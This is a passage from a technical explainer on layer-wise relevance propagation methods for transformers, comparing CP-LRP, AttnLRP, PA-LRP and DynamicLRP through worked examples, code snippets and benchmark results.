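Neither rule needs a backward pass of its own. PyTorch has a function, `detach()`, that leaves a number unchanged but stops gradients from flowing through it. Ali and colleagues insert it in two places:

```
weights = softmax(scores).detach()
output  = weights @ values

sigma   = sqrt(variance + eps).detach()
normed  = (x - mean) / sigma
```

The model's predictions stay the same. One then runs ordinary gradient×input on the chosen logit or logit difference.

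This works because gradient×input agrees with the plain rule in linear layers, and detaching makes both operations linear. Arras and colleagues give proofs for each type of layer. They also note that an explicit LRP rule needs a stabiliser in its denominator, while the gradient version avoids this division. In the LayerNorm rule, for example, the denominator xⱼ − μ is close to zero for any entry near the mean.

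Detaching also saves time because there are fewer gradients to compute. On a set of movie reviews, Ali and colleagues needed 0.012 seconds per explanation with detaching, compared with 0.017 for unmodified gradient×input.

Their implementation still used the ordinary gradient at the activation functions in the MLPs, so the original results come from a mixture of LRP and gradient×input. For a GELU with an input of 1, the ordinary gradient multiplies the relevance by 1.08/0.84, or about 1.29, so conservation fails there as well. The same trick can fix this if the activation function is written as its input times the ratio of output to input and the ratio is detached, which yields the identity rule. According to Arras and colleagues, the first implementation to cover a complete transformer in this way appeared in 2023.

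### The original experiments

Ali and colleagues first compared the sum of the shares with the model's output for two models. One classified the sentiment of movie reviews from the SST-2 dataset, and the other, a graph transformer, recognised handwritten digits in MNIST images cut into small patches. With both rules in place, the sums followed the outputs much more closely than those of gradient×input, whose sums on MNIST were almost anticorrelated with the outputs. Ali and colleagues attribute the remaining mismatch to biases in the linear layers. The sums cover embeddings that already include position information, and *Revisiting LRP* later objected that existing LRP methods violate conservation by ignoring how transformers encode position.

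They then tested the methods' rankings of the inputs on seven text tasks, the digits and a set of molecules. In the word-adding test, every word of a sentence starts as a placeholder for an unknown word. The experimenters restore the original words one at a time, most relevant first, and record the probability of the correct class. A larger area under the curve of these probabilities is better. The word-removing test starts with the full sentence and replaces words in order of increasing absolute relevance. It measures the squared change in the model's output, so a smaller area is better.

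| Method | SST-2, adding (higher is better) | SST-2, removing (lower is better) | IMDB reviews, adding (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 3.97 | 0.673 |
| Gradient×input | 0.847 | 2.10 | 0.920 |
| Attention rule only | 0.855 | 2.02 | 0.911 |
| Normalisation rule only | 0.907 | 1.78 | 0.935 |
| Both rules | 0.908 | 1.56 | 0.939 |

The two rules together had the best scores in both tests on all nine tasks, ahead of several methods based on attention weights. But nearly all of the gain in the adding test came from the normalisation rule. Alone, it accounted for 0.060 of the 0.061 improvement over gradient×input on SST-2, and for roughly four fifths or more of the improvement on the other eight tasks. The attention rule alone made the result slightly worse on the IMDB reviews and the molecules.

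The attention rule helps more in the removing test on SST-2, where adding it to the normalisation rule lowers the error from 1.78 to 1.56. But when used alone in the same test, it raises the error on three of the nine tasks, including one of the two dialogue datasets, where the error goes from 1.57 to 1.69.

These results do not show that conservation improved the rankings. Both tests use only the order of the inputs, so multiplying all the shares by ten would not change the score. A method can also rank the inputs well when its shares do not add up to the output. On the MNIST digits, the sums for gradient×input were far off, yet it scored 0.942 in the adding test, against 0.948 for both rules together.

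Gradient×input produces much weaker rankings on language models. Arras and colleagues used it to explain why a model preferred the singular or plural form of a verb, and checked whether the verb's subject was among the two most relevant tokens. In the small version of GPT-2, it was for 26% of sentences, compared with 28% for random scores. In the newer Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 37% and 24%. Gradient×input is therefore a poor default for such models, though these results do not separate the effect of normalisation from that of attention.

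### What the constants leave out

CP-LRP assigns no relevance to queries and keys, so it cannot explain why a head attended where it did. In the small head, replacing the query with zero would make the weights equal and raise the output from 2 to 3.5. The query therefore lowers the output by 1.5, but CP-LRP assigns it 0. Gradient×input assigned it −1.11, which at least had the right sign.

Suppose a prompt lists several people and their jobs and then asks for Maria's. A head might find the right entry because its query contains her name, and then copy the word "dentist". CP-LRP would credit "dentist" with the head's output and give the name in the question no credit through that head, even though the name directed the head to the entry. The name could still receive relevance through the values of other heads. Similarly, an early component gets no credit for information that later heads use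 only in their queries and keys. Achtibat and colleagues designed AttnLRP to propagate relevance through queries and keys as well.

Fixing the normalisation factor seems to be less of a problem than fixing the attention weights. At the last normalisation, σ scales all the logits together (apart from the part due to the trained shift), so it affects the size of a logit difference but not which token is ahead. In earlier layers, σ changes the size of the vector that a block receives, which can change what the block computes because blocks are not linear.

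The omission matters when someone uses the shares to predict how a change to the text would affect the output. Ali and colleagues looked for name bias in DistilBERT, a small sentiment classifier, by using their method to explain the difference between its positive and negative outputs on movie reviews. They found no consistent difference between male and female names, but "lee", "barry" and "coen" pushed most strongly towards a positive verdict, while "chan", "castro" and "saddam hussein" were among the names that pushed most strongly towards a negative one. They preferred this to swapping names in template sentences, because such sentences may be unlike anything in the training data.

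A different name would also change the attention weights, which the method holds fixed. The ranking is thus a good reason to suspect that "chan" lowers a review's score, but measuring by how much requires replacing the name and rerunning the classifier.

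## Sending relevance through the attention weights

CP-LRP sends all of a head's relevance to the values, whereas AttnLRP sends half of it to the attention weights and then back through the softmax to the queries and keys. This requires two new rules, one for products whose factors both depend on the input and one for the softmax. AttnLRP keeps the ε rule for linear layers and the identity rule for activation functions.

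### An equal split for products

An attention head multiplies activations twice, queries by keys to get the scores and attention weights by values to get the output. For a single product y = u₁u₂, gradient×input credits each factor with the whole product. The shares add up to 2y, so a first-order Taylor expansion around the actual input needs a constant of −y to equal y. Achtibat and colleagues divide this constant equally between the factors, which leaves each with y/2. With N factors, each gets 1/N of the relevance.

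Shapley values also split relevance equally among the N factors of a product if missing factors are set to zero. The product then stays at zero until the last factor is added, and each factor is last in 1/N of the possible orders. Unlike the proportional rule of Ding and colleagues, the equal split has no denominator that could come close to zero.

A head's output is a sum of such products. For one position, entry e of the output is yₑ = Σᵢ pᵢvᵢₑ, where pᵢ is the attention weight on token i and vᵢₑ is an entry of its value vector. A sum is a linear layer, so the plain rule first divides the relevance of yₑ among the terms pᵢvᵢₑ, and the equal split then halves each term's share:

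R(vᵢₑ) = pᵢvᵢₑ / (2yₑ) · R(yₑ)

R(pᵢ) = Σₑ pᵢvᵢₑ / (2yₑ) · R(yₑ)

In practice, the denominators also contain a small ε. An attention weight scales every entry of the value vector, so it receives relevance from all of them. A value vector receives relevance from every position that attends to it. The same rule applies to the product of queries and keys.

Earlier versions of LRP lacked the factor of 2. They applied a rule for linear layers twice, once treating the attention weights as constants and once treating the values as constants. The weights and the values each received the full relevance, so the total doubled. Achtibat and colleagues prove this for both the ε rule and the z⁺ rule.

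### The softmax rule and its bias

If the score of token i rises slightly, its own attention weight rises at a rate of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the weight of every other token j falls at a rate of pᵢpⱼ. Expanding the softmax around the actual scores gives

pⱼ = pⱼ · (sⱼ − Σᵢ pᵢsᵢ) + bⱼ

where bⱼ is whatever the linear part leaves over. The scores then share the relevance of pⱼ in proportion to their terms in the linear part, and bⱼ absorbs the rest. Adding up over all the weights gives the rule for a score:

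R(sᵢ) = sᵢ · (R(pᵢ) − pᵢ · Σⱼ R(pⱼ))

The bracket is the relevance that a token's weight received minus the relevance it would have received if the total had been divided in proportion to the attention weights. A token with 80% of the attention but only 40% of the relevance gets a negative bracket, because moving attention towards it would have lowered the output. The rule then multiplies the bracket by the token's score.

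Ali and colleagues argued that a good decomposition should assign no relevance to a bias. Achtibat and colleagues agree for products and for RMSNorm, which output zero when their inputs are zero. But a softmax over N scores of zero outputs 1/N for each, which can't be attributed to any of the scores. They treat this default output as a hidden bias and count the relevance it absorbs as preserved, as Bach and colleagues did for ordinary biases.

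The softmax's bias is only partly like an ordinary bias. A linear layer adds the same constant to every input, but the softmax's bias changes with the scores because it also contains the error of the linear approximation. For scores of 1.39 and 0, the biases are 0.58 and 0.42. Each differs from the default output of 0.5 by 0.08, which is the approximation error.

There is also a practical reason for the bias. Voita and colleagues divided it equally among the scores, and other variants skipped the softmax by passing each weight's relevance straight to its score. Both methods can give relevance to a score of exactly zero, and the shares then become extremely large at the next step, which can also happen when an ordinary bias is split equally. Achtibat and colleagues compared these methods with AttnLRP and CP-LRP by explaining why Llama 2-7b, given a passage about Mount Everest, continued "the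 1922 expedition reached 8," with a 3. Relevance values stayed between −4 and 4 with AttnLRP and CP-LRP, but reached about 10¹⁵ with the other two methods, whose heatmaps looked like random noise.

In the same example, AttnLRP assigned the most relevance to the correct token in the passage. CP-LRP assigned a lot to the start-of-sequence token and some to unrelated words such as "attracts". This is a single prompt, but AttnLRP also scored higher than CP-LRP in removal tests on that model.

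AttnLRP passes each entry's relevance through normalisation unchanged, as CP-LRP does when it treats the divisor as a constant. Achtibat and colleagues derive this rule from a Taylor expansion around zero. At zero, each normalised entry depends only on its own input, so that input receives all of the entry's relevance, including the bias's share.

The rules for normalisation and softmax thus use different reference points. Expanding LayerNorm around the actual input would assign nearly all the relevance to the bias term, which Achtibat and colleagues reject as not meaningful. They accept a similar loss of relevance to the bias term in the softmax because its output at zero is not zero. Their choice is defensible, but it shows that the Taylor framework alone does not determine the propagation rules.

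### What the small attention head receives

In the small attention head described earlier, tokens a and b have scores of 1.39 and 0, weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and values of 1 and 6. The output and its relevance are both 2. AttnLRP divides this relevance in four steps.

1. The sum 0.8 + 1.2 gives 0.8 to a's product of weight and value and 1.2 to b's.
2. The equal split gives the values 0.4 and 0.6, and the weights 0.4 and 0.6.
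3. The weights now hold a relevance of 1 in total. The score of a gets 1.39 × (0.4 − 0.8 × 1) = −0.55, and the score of b gets 0 × (0.6 − 0.2 × 1) = 0.
4. The score of a is its key times the query, so each of these gets half of −0.55, or −0.28.

In total, a receives 0.12, b receives 0.6 and the query receives −0.28, which add up to 0.45. The softmax bias absorbs the remaining 1.55, which is more than the 1 that reached the softmax, because the scores received a negative amount.

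| Method | a | b | Query | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | −0.31 | 1.2 | −1.11 | −0.22 |
| CP-LRP | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 2 |
| AttnLRP | 0.12 | 0.6 | −0.28 | 0.45 |
| Effect of setting each vector to zero | −1 | 1.2 | −1.5 | −1.3 |

AttnLRP gives the query relevance with the correct sign, which CP-LRP cannot do, but the magnitude is less than a fifth of the query's actual effect. It also assigns much less relevance to *a* than to *b*. The relevance of *a* is still positive, even though removing *a* increases the output.

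The relevance shares that pass through the values are half as large as in gradient×input, because they go through one product. The shares that pass through the query and the keys are a quarter as large, because they go through two. CP-LRP keeps the value shares at their full gradient×input size and drops the query and key shares.

AttnLRP halves the relevance sent through the values, and this compounds across layers. A path through the values of three heads in successive layers keeps one eighth of the relevance that CP-LRP would send along it, while a path that stays in the residual stream keeps all of it. AttnLRP therefore gives less weight than CP-LRP to information that passed through many heads. This happens because AttnLRP assigns half the relevance to the attention weights and the softmax then absorbs much of that half, but it is not a stated goal of the derivation.

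Absorption also makes mistakes harder to notice. The usual check is to set all biases to zero and test whether the shares add up to the logit. AttnLRP fails this check even when the code is correct, because the softmax bias is not a parameter one can set to zero.

*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani et al., 2026) gives an example of a fault that such a check can detect. The paper extends AttnLRP to vision transformers that merge image patches or restrict attention to local windows. AttnLRP has no rules for these operations, so a simple extension uses raw gradients for them. When this simple extension was applied to five such models, the relevance either collapsed to exactly zero deep in the network or grew several times too large. The usual localisation tests did not reveal the fault, because the heatmaps still located the object in the image. The paper's own method keeps most of AttnLRP's framework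 but uses CP-LRP's rule for attention.

### When a head is certain

The softmax rule depends on the local slope of the softmax, which is close to zero when one token has nearly all the attention. Suppose the score of a in the small head were 4.6 instead of 1.39. The weights would be 0.99 and 0.01, and the output would be 1.05. Setting the query to zero would still make the weights equal and raise the output to 3.5, so the query's effect would grow from −1.5 to −2.45. However, the query's AttnLRP share would shrink from −0.28 to −0.06.

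This weakens the main argument for AttnLRP over CP-LRP. In the earlier example of a prompt that asks for Maria's job, CP-LRP gave no credit to her name in the question through the head that looked up her entry. If that head puts nearly all its attention on the entry, AttnLRP gives the name almost no credit either. The softmax rule gives substantial credit to a head's queries and keys only when its attention is divided.

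Achtibat and colleagues discuss the vanishing slope mainly for the softmax at the end of the model. When one token's probability is close to 1, that softmax absorbs all the relevance and none reaches the input, so they always start from the logit. They note that inside an attention head, relevance can still flow through the values. This keeps the explanation from disappearing, but the query's share of the relevance is still lost.

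The slope can also be too steep. If both scores in the small head were 5, the weights would be equal and the output would be 3.5. Going by the slope, setting the score of a to zero would raise the output by 6.25, but the actual rise would be 2.47. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) suggests that such linearisation errors are probably a major reason why AttnLRP agreed less well with leave-one-out than CP-LRP did in the paper's tests on BERT, an older language model.

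Their second objection is that equal attention weights reflect the softmax's default behaviour, not evidence from the input, yet LRP distributes relevance as if they were evidence. The objection seems to apply more to the value route than to the softmax rule, which passes no relevance to scores of zero and has a bias meant to absorb the default.

For vision transformers, Achtibat and colleagues suggest an optional variant that applies the z⁺ rule to the linearised softmax. In the small head, it would give a's score a relevance of +0.11 instead of −0.55, because it counts how a higher score raises a's own weight but ignores how it lowers b's. The variant is slower. Where speed matters, they recommend skipping the softmax as CP-LRP does, since the two methods scored almost the same on standard vision transformers.

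### AttnLRP as a modified gradient

Achtibat and colleagues first implemented AttnLRP in a library called LXT, which replaces PyTorch's backward function for each type of layer with one that computes relevance. Arras and colleagues show that this is unnecessary, because AttnLRP is gradient×input on a network with a few detached terms, like CP-LRP. The only new element is a product that lets half of its gradient through:

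```
def half(y):
    return 0.5 * y + (0.5 * y).detach()

scores  = half(queries @ keys.T) / sqrt(d)
weights = softmax(scores)
output  = half(weights @ values)
```

The function `half` returns its input unchanged, so the model's predictions stay the same. On the backward pass, only the first term has a gradient, so each factor of the product gets half of its usual gradient×input share, which is the equal split.

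The softmax needs no change because, by the chain rule, computing gradient×input at its outputs and inputs gives the AttnLRP rule, R(sᵢ) = sᵢ · (R(pᵢ) − pᵢ · Σⱼ R(pⱼ)). Normalisation and activation functions use the same detached terms as in CP-LRP.

Arras and colleagues timed the two implementations on the first 1,000 sentences of their grammar benchmark, using two types of Nvidia GPU. At the median, the gradient version was 1.83 to 1.98 times as fast on BERT-base and 1.54 to 1.61 times as fast on Llama-3.2-1B.

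LXT has since adopted its own gradient version. Its *Quickstart* describes this version as identical to the original but more efficient, while the *Quickstart for the Mathematical Explicit Version* recommends the older code for debugging and for understanding how the rules work. To compute relevance, a user patches the model class, runs the model, calls the backward pass on a logit and multiplies the embeddings by their gradients. The relevance of any hidden layer can be computed in the same way.

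The method works better on some models than on others. GPT-2 mostly outputs negative logits, which according to LXT can reverse the signs in a heatmap, especially for short prompts. The suggested remedy is to explain the chosen logit minus the average logit, or to switch to CP-LRP. For Qwen 3, a more recent model from Alibaba, LXT's package page warns that the attribution is biased towards the first token.

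### The same function, different shares

LRP lacks implementation invariance, so two networks that compute the same function can get different attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues showed this with rearranged ReLUs, and You and colleagues later showed it for AttnLRP's product rule, using the function x₁x₂x₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4.

A network can compute this function as (x₁x₂)x₃. The output of 24 then divides into 12 for x₃ and 12 for the intermediate product, which passes 6 each to x₁ and x₂. If the network computes x₁(x₂x₃) instead, x₁ gets 12, and x₂ and x₃ get 6 each.

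| Order of multiplication | x₁ = 2 | x₂ = 3 | x₃ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| All three at once | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The last row uses the version of the rule for three factors. Shapley values and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero also give 8 to each input, whatever the order. Leave-one-out gives 24 to each.

The same thing can happen in linear attention, which has no softmax. A head there multiplies queries, keys and values together, and it can multiply the queries by the keys first or the keys by the values first. Multiplying the keys by the values first is useful for long texts because it avoids computing a score for every pair of tokens.

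You et al. built two such networks to recognise MNIST digits from images reduced to 14 × 14 pixels. The networks shared all their weights and differed only in the order of multiplication, so they gave identical outputs, with 85% accuracy. The researchers compared the heatmaps by correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| Method | Between the two networks | With leave-one-out, first network | With leave-one-out, second network |
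|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.79 | 0.07 | −0.07 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.37 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The networks differ because each matrix product halves the relevance that passes through it. If the queries and keys are multiplied first, the values keep half the relevance, and the queries and keys each keep a quarter. If the keys and values are multiplied first, the queries keep half, and the keys and values each keep a quarter. A pixel that matters mainly as a value therefore receives half as much relevance through that route in the second order as in the first.

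The experiment does not show that AttnLRP is worse than integrated gradients. Integrated gradients gave the same heatmap for both networks, but that heatmap correlated negatively with the effect of removing pixels. You et al. conclude that invariance is necessary but not sufficient. Their networks are also very small, and a standard transformer has a softmax between the two products, which prevents regrouping them.

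Standard attention has a similar problem, however, because AttnLRP inherits a weakness of gradient×input: a constant added to every score shifts relevance between the tokens, although the softmax ignores it. If the scores are products of the query with each token's key, as before, AttnLRP gives for the small head:

| Scores of a and b | Weights | a | b | Query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 and 0 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.60 | −0.28 |
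| 0 and −1.39 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.32 | −0.28 |
| 2.39 and 1 | 0.8 and 0.2 | −0.08 | 0.80 | −0.28 |

The sum stays at 0.45, but lowering both scores by 1.39 makes a's share larger than b's, and raising them by 1 makes a's share negative. Adding a constant c to both scores moves 0.2c from a to b, and this amount has no upper limit. CP-LRP gives 0.8 and 1.2 in every row because it uses only the weights.

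How much of this change in relevance reaches the input tokens depends on where the constant comes from. Some models add a bias vector to every key, which raises all of a query's scores by the same amount. The bias then absorbs the change, and the tokens keep their shares. But if the vectors of all tokens share a component that the key matrix turns into the constant, the change does reach the tokens. AttnLRP could then produce different heatmaps for two models that give the same output for every prompt.

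### Whether invariance is the right demand

One could reply that LRP is supposed to describe a computation. A network that forms x₁x₂ as an intermediate step computes differently from one that forms x₂x₃, even if their outputs are equal, and an explanation of the computation may reflect that difference. This reply is convincing for internal components. Two networks that compute the same function need not have the same heads or neurons, so it often makes no sense to ask whether a head gets the same share of relevance in both.

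It is less convincing for input tokens. Someone who asks which words led to an answer does not want the explanation to depend on whether a programmer chose the faster order of multiplication. It is even less convincing for the constant in the scores, because the softmax cancels the constant, so nothing later in the network depends on it. An explanation that changes with this constant does not describe the computation any better.

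You et al. suggest treating larger parts of the attention block as a single unit. This has a precedent in image networks, where LRP gave inconsistent results for batch normalisation until researchers merged it with the neighbouring layer before propagating relevance. In the example with three factors, treating the multiplication as a single unit assigns a relevance of 8 to each input in either order of multiplication. A rule for a whole attention head would likewise have to depend only on how the head's output changes with the queries, keys and values, so that neither the order of multiplication nor a constant in the scores could affect the result.

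You et al. leave the design of such a rule to future work. Its designer would also have to decide where each unit ends, and two equivalent networks could still get different attributions if they differ across those boundaries. Treating the whole network as one unit is the only way to rule this out, but dividing its output in one step means returning to Shapley values or integrated gradients, which require many runs of the model and a choice of baseline.

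## Position encodings, gated layers and expert routing

CP-LRP and AttnLRP have rules for linear layers, activation functions, normalisation and attention, which nearly all transformers share. Transformers also need to represent word order, and many newer ones multiply signals by gates or send each token through only a few of many MLPs. Applying LRP to these parts requires deciding which quantities can receive relevance and which count as constants.

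### Where position enters the network

Attention on its own takes no account of word order. GPT-2 and BERT encode it by adding a position vector to each token's embedding. Llama uses rotary encoding, which rotates every query and key by angles proportional to the token's position, so their dot product depends on the distance between the tokens. The ALiBi method lowers each attention score by a penalty that grows with distance.

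*Revisiting LRP* argues that existing rules fail to give position its own relevance. If a model adds position vectors to its token embeddings, the first layer receives z = E + P, where E is the token's embedding and P is the position vector. Relevance measured at z is complete but doesn't separate the two, while relevance measured at E alone omits P's share. In DeiT, a vision transformer that adds position vectors, position accounted for 16.75% of total relevance in the tiny model, 22.39% in the small and 9.22% in the base.

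Rotary encoding does not lose relevance in this way. The rotation for a given position is a fixed matrix, so the plain rule passes all the relevance of a rotated query back to the unrotated query. The objection is that this gives the token's content credit that may be due to its position.

### A store of positional relevance for each layer

*Revisiting LRP* proposes a remedy, PA-LRP, which treats each input as a token paired with its position. Token i has an embedding Eᵢ and one positional entry Pᵢₖ for each layer k. Relevance that reaches a positional entry stays there.

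With added position vectors there is only one entry, and the ε rule divides the relevance of each number in z:

R(Pᵢ) = Pᵢ / (Pᵢ + Eᵢ + ε) · R(zᵢ)

If the token supplies 0.3 and the position 0.1, a relevance of 2 divides into 1.5 and 0.5. For rotary encoding, the rotated query q̃ᵢ is the product of a rotation matrix and the query, so AttnLRP's equal split gives half its relevance to the rotation. The same applies to the rotated key k̃ᵢ:

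R(Pᵢₖ) = ½ R(q̃ᵢ) + ½ R(k̃ᵢ)

All other operations follow AttnLRP. A token's final score is the sum of only the positive relevance in its embedding and positional entries.

The conservation proof for rotary models works layer by layer. Each layer keeps some relevance in its store and passes the rest down, so the relevance in the stores and the embeddings adds up to the full output. The proof assumes that the underlying LRP method conserves relevance, but in AttnLRP the softmax bias absorbs some of it. The final scores don't conserve relevance either, because negative values are discarded. If one token has a relevance of 3 and another has −1, the output is 2 but the remaining scores add up to 3.

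*Revisiting LRP* also constructs a case meant to show that the standard rules fail. An ALiBi head receives two tokens, has query, key and value matrices of zero, and adds a constant b to every value. The standard rules give both tokens zero relevance, which the paper calls unfaithful because position determines the output. But zero is a reasonable share for the tokens' content, which has no effect on the output. The construction also leaves out the softmax, which would make the attention weights sum to one, so the head would output b regardless of position.

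A problem with the proposed rule for ALiBi is that it assigns relevance based on the tokens' absolute positions, although the penalty depends only on the distance between them. The rule divides the relevance of a penalty proportional to i − j as if position i had contributed i and position j had contributed −j. Tokens at positions 3 and 2 therefore receive 3 and −2 times the penalty's relevance, while tokens at positions 1,001 and 1,000 receive 1,001 and −1,000 times. The paper prints the second share without its minus sign, but the shares add up to the penalty's relevance only with it. None of the models in the paper's experiments uses ALiBi.

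### Does positional relevance improve the rankings?

The language experiments restore or remove words in order of relevance, as Ali and colleagues did. These are the results for restoring words, with the area under the curve of the model's output first (higher is better) and the squared error second (lower is better):

| Model and task | AttnLRP | Positional relevance only | PA-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
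| Llama 2-7B, film reviews | 0.779 / 7.63 | 0.771 / 6.79 | 0.796 / 6.52 |
| TinyLlama, film reviews | 0.803 / 8.07 | 0.788 / 3.92 | 0.806 / 4.92 |
| Llama 3-8B, multiple choice | 0.365 / 66.4 | 0.374 / 61.0 | 0.377 / 61.3 |
| Llama 3-8B, next token | 0.559 / 41.7 | 0.557 / 40.5 | 0.562 / 40.5 |

PA-LRP beats AttnLRP in every row, though often by little. *Revisiting LRP* reports a 51.41% lower error on TinyLlama, but that figure is for positional relevance alone. The full PA-LRP method lowered the error by 39%. When words were removed instead, its error on TinyLlama was slightly higher than AttnLRP's (4.08 against 4.03).

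Surprisingly, positional relevance alone does about as well as AttnLRP. This may be because the rotary rule assigns half the relevance of a token's query and key to its positional entry, even when a key matched a query because of the word's meaning. The "positional" score is therefore largely a sum of query and key relevance over all layers, and one could compute almost the same ranking without considering position.

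How PA-LRP collects relevance also affects its results. On Llama 2-7B, dropping the separate stores reduced the area from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779. The experiments do not include a version of AttnLRP that gathers positive relevance at every layer in the same way, so they cannot show how much of the gain comes from position.

DeiT gives a cleaner test because its position vectors enter only once, by addition. When the experimenters masked the least relevant image patches first, PA-LRP's ranking preserved the model's prediction better than AttnLRP's, by an average of 3.97 points across the three model sizes. When they masked the most relevant patches first, AttnLRP did better in three of six comparisons, by at most about 1.2 points. PA-LRP's heatmaps also matched object outlines better, with overlap scores of 51.4 against 50.1 on the base model and 55.9 against 52.9 on the tiny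 one. Positional relevance seems to spread over whole objects, which helps in the outline test but may not help find the few patches that matter most.

### Gated MLPs

In Llama and many other recent models, each MLP neuron computes two numbers from the residual stream, a signal u and a gate g. Its activation is SiLU(g) · u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ) is a smooth function similar to ReLU. If g = 2 and u = 3, SiLU(g) is 1.76 and the activation is 5.28.

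Suppose the neuron's relevance is also 5.28. One can freeze the gate, as CP-LRP freezes attention weights, or apply AttnLRP's equal split.

| Method | Signal | Gate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 5.28 | 6.54 | 11.83 |
| Frozen gate | 5.28 | 0 | 5.28 |
| Equal split | 2.64 | 2.64 | 5.28 |
| Effect of setting each to zero | 5.28 | 5.28 | 10.57 |

The gate and the signal matter equally to a gated neuron's output, because setting either to zero makes the output zero. Freezing the gate, or treating its value as a constant, traces only where the signal came from, given how far the gate was open. If the gate opens only in French text and the signal carries the meaning of a noun, freezing the gate gives the components that recognised the language no credit through this neuron.

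The choice of rule matters less for token relevance here than in attention. The signal and gate are both computed from the same vector at the same position, and SiLU is zero at zero, so the identity rule needs no bias to absorb relevance. In an MLP without bias terms, such as Llama's, both rules return the same total relevance to that position, but they divide it differently among the vector's entries and therefore among the earlier heads and MLPs that wrote those entries. The tokens' totals can differ only in earlier layers, where those heads took input from different tokens.

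### Expert routing

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP in a layer with several, called experts. A small linear layer, the router, scores the experts for each token. The model runs only the highest-scoring experts and adds up their outputs, weighted by a softmax. Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on models including Mixtral 8x7b, which has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. They single out routers as hard to explain because routers combine several of the operations that standard LRP rules handle badly.

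The same numbers used for the small attention head can describe a router, with two chosen experts replacing tokens a and b. The output is still 2. Freezing the weights gives the experts relevance of 0.8 and 1.2. AttnLRP's rules give 0.4 and 0.6 to the experts, and −0.55 and 0 to the router's scores.

The experts and the router all take the same residual vector as input, so these amounts are added together there. With AttnLRP's rules, the layer passes back a relevance of 0.45 to that vector, compared with 2 when the routing weights are frozen. If the router gave almost all its weight to one expert, the layer would pass back about half the relevance it received. The residual stream carries relevance around the layer without loss, so these rules make expert layers look less important than the path that bypasses them. Freezing the router avoids this but assigns no relevance to whatever determined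 the routing.

Neither treatment explains why the model chose these two experts. If a third expert's router score were 0.01 below the second's, a tiny change in the input could make the model select the third instead and alter the output abruptly. But the third expert has zero weight, so it receives zero relevance. One way to explain the selection is to start LRP from the second expert's router score minus the third's, which LRP can divide among the tokens just as it divides a logit difference.

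### Rules for elementary operations

Each new kind of layer usually needs new code. LXT, the AttnLRP library, supports a short list of model families and needs adapting for any other. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee, Smith-Halverson and Millan Arias, 2025) avoids this by defining rules for 47 elementary tensor operations, such as addition, matrix multiplication and reshaping. Its method, DynamicLRP, follows the graph of operations that PyTorch records for computing gradients. It processes an operation only after relevance has arrived from every later operation that used its result.

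The difficulty is that this graph does not keep every number LRP needs. For c = a + b, both derivatives are 1, so PyTorch can discard a and b to save memory. LRP needs them to divide the relevance of c. DynamicLRP then creates what Lee and colleagues call a promise, which postpones the division:

1. The search continues from the addition towards the input, recording the forward calculation and the relevance rule of each operation it passes.
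2. It stops at an operation whose output PyTorch has kept or can recompute.
3. DynamicLRP repeats the recorded forward calculations from there to recover a and b.
4. It divides the relevance of c and sends the shares through the recorded rules to the points where the search stopped.

The search always succeeds because every path ends at a parameter or an input, and PyTorch keeps both. When promises depend on one another, the method resolves them in order. Residual connections can cause a deadlock, in which a branch needs a value from beyond an operation that is itself waiting for that branch. DynamicLRP lets the search look ahead for the value but holds back the relevance until all of it has arrived, so each operation passes on its relevance exactly once.

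The overhead depends on how many operations need a promise and how far each search has to go. In the language model RoBERTa-large, 243 of 1,465 operations needed one. In the image network VGG16, 32 of 90 did, but the missing values were always available at the next operation. Lee and colleagues also store the search paths so that later explanations of the same model can reuse them.

DynamicLRP covered 31,464 of 31,465 operations in 15 models for text, images and sound, without model-specific code. The one exception was in Wav2Vec2, a speech model. The models include Mamba, a language model built on recurrence instead of attention.

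### Covering an operation and choosing its rule

Coverage means only that the method has a rule for each operation, but the same operation can need different rules in different places. For example, multiplication occurs in gated MLPs, where an equal split is defensible, and in RMSNorm, where the model multiplies each entry by one over the root mean square.

In the earlier example with entries of 3 and 4, CP-LRP gives the 3 all the relevance of its normalised entry, 0.85. A tool that split every product equally would assign half of that relevance to the divisor. If it then divided that half between the entries in proportion to their squares, 9 and 16, the 3 would receive 0.58 in total and the 4 would receive 0.27. These shares add up to 0.85, but the 4's share has the wrong sign, because increasing the 4 would lower the normalised value of the 3.

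DynamicLRP's rule for addition raises a similar doubt. For a sum a + b, the rule assigns |a| / (|a| + |b|) of the relevance to a. This is the absolute-value rule that Bach and colleagues' example of 3 and −1 calls into question. Every residual connection is an addition, so a block that lowers a value in the residual stream can still appear to have raised it.

DynamicLRP scored lower than AttnLRP in the removal tests on Llama-3.2-1B, with 3.18 against 3.73 on film reviews and 2.59 against 3.16 on Wikipedia text (higher is better). These results contradict the claim in the abstract of *Always Keep Your Promises* that DynamicLRP matches or surpasses specialised implementations.

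Lee and colleagues attribute the gap to DynamicLRP spreading relevance more widely, while rank-based tests favour sharp peaks. But spreading can lower a rank-based score only if it changes the order of the tokens. A difference in rules is at least as likely a cause. Lee and colleagues set γ to 1 in the linear layers, whereas AttnLRP uses the ε rule for language models, and the addition rule may matter too. Because the comparison changes several rules at once, it cannot isolate the effect of any one of them.

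DynamicLRP did better on question answering, where the test was whether the token ranked most relevant fell inside the answer the model had picked from a passage. On BERT, it did so in 98.6% of cases with DynamicLRP and 80.5% with AttnLRP. DynamicLRP scored 88.9% on RoBERTa-large and 98.6% on Flan-T5-large. There were no AttnLRP results for these two models because the existing code did not support them. Broad coverage is most useful for such models, since researchers would otherwise have to write the rules by hand.

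The PyPI package *autoLRP*, which also works on elementary operations in PyTorch, requires the relevance reaching the input to equal the logit. AttnLRP's softmax rule is designed not to meet this requirement, so *autoLRP*, which can also process a softmax, needs a different rule for it.

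## Splitting a logit among heads and layers

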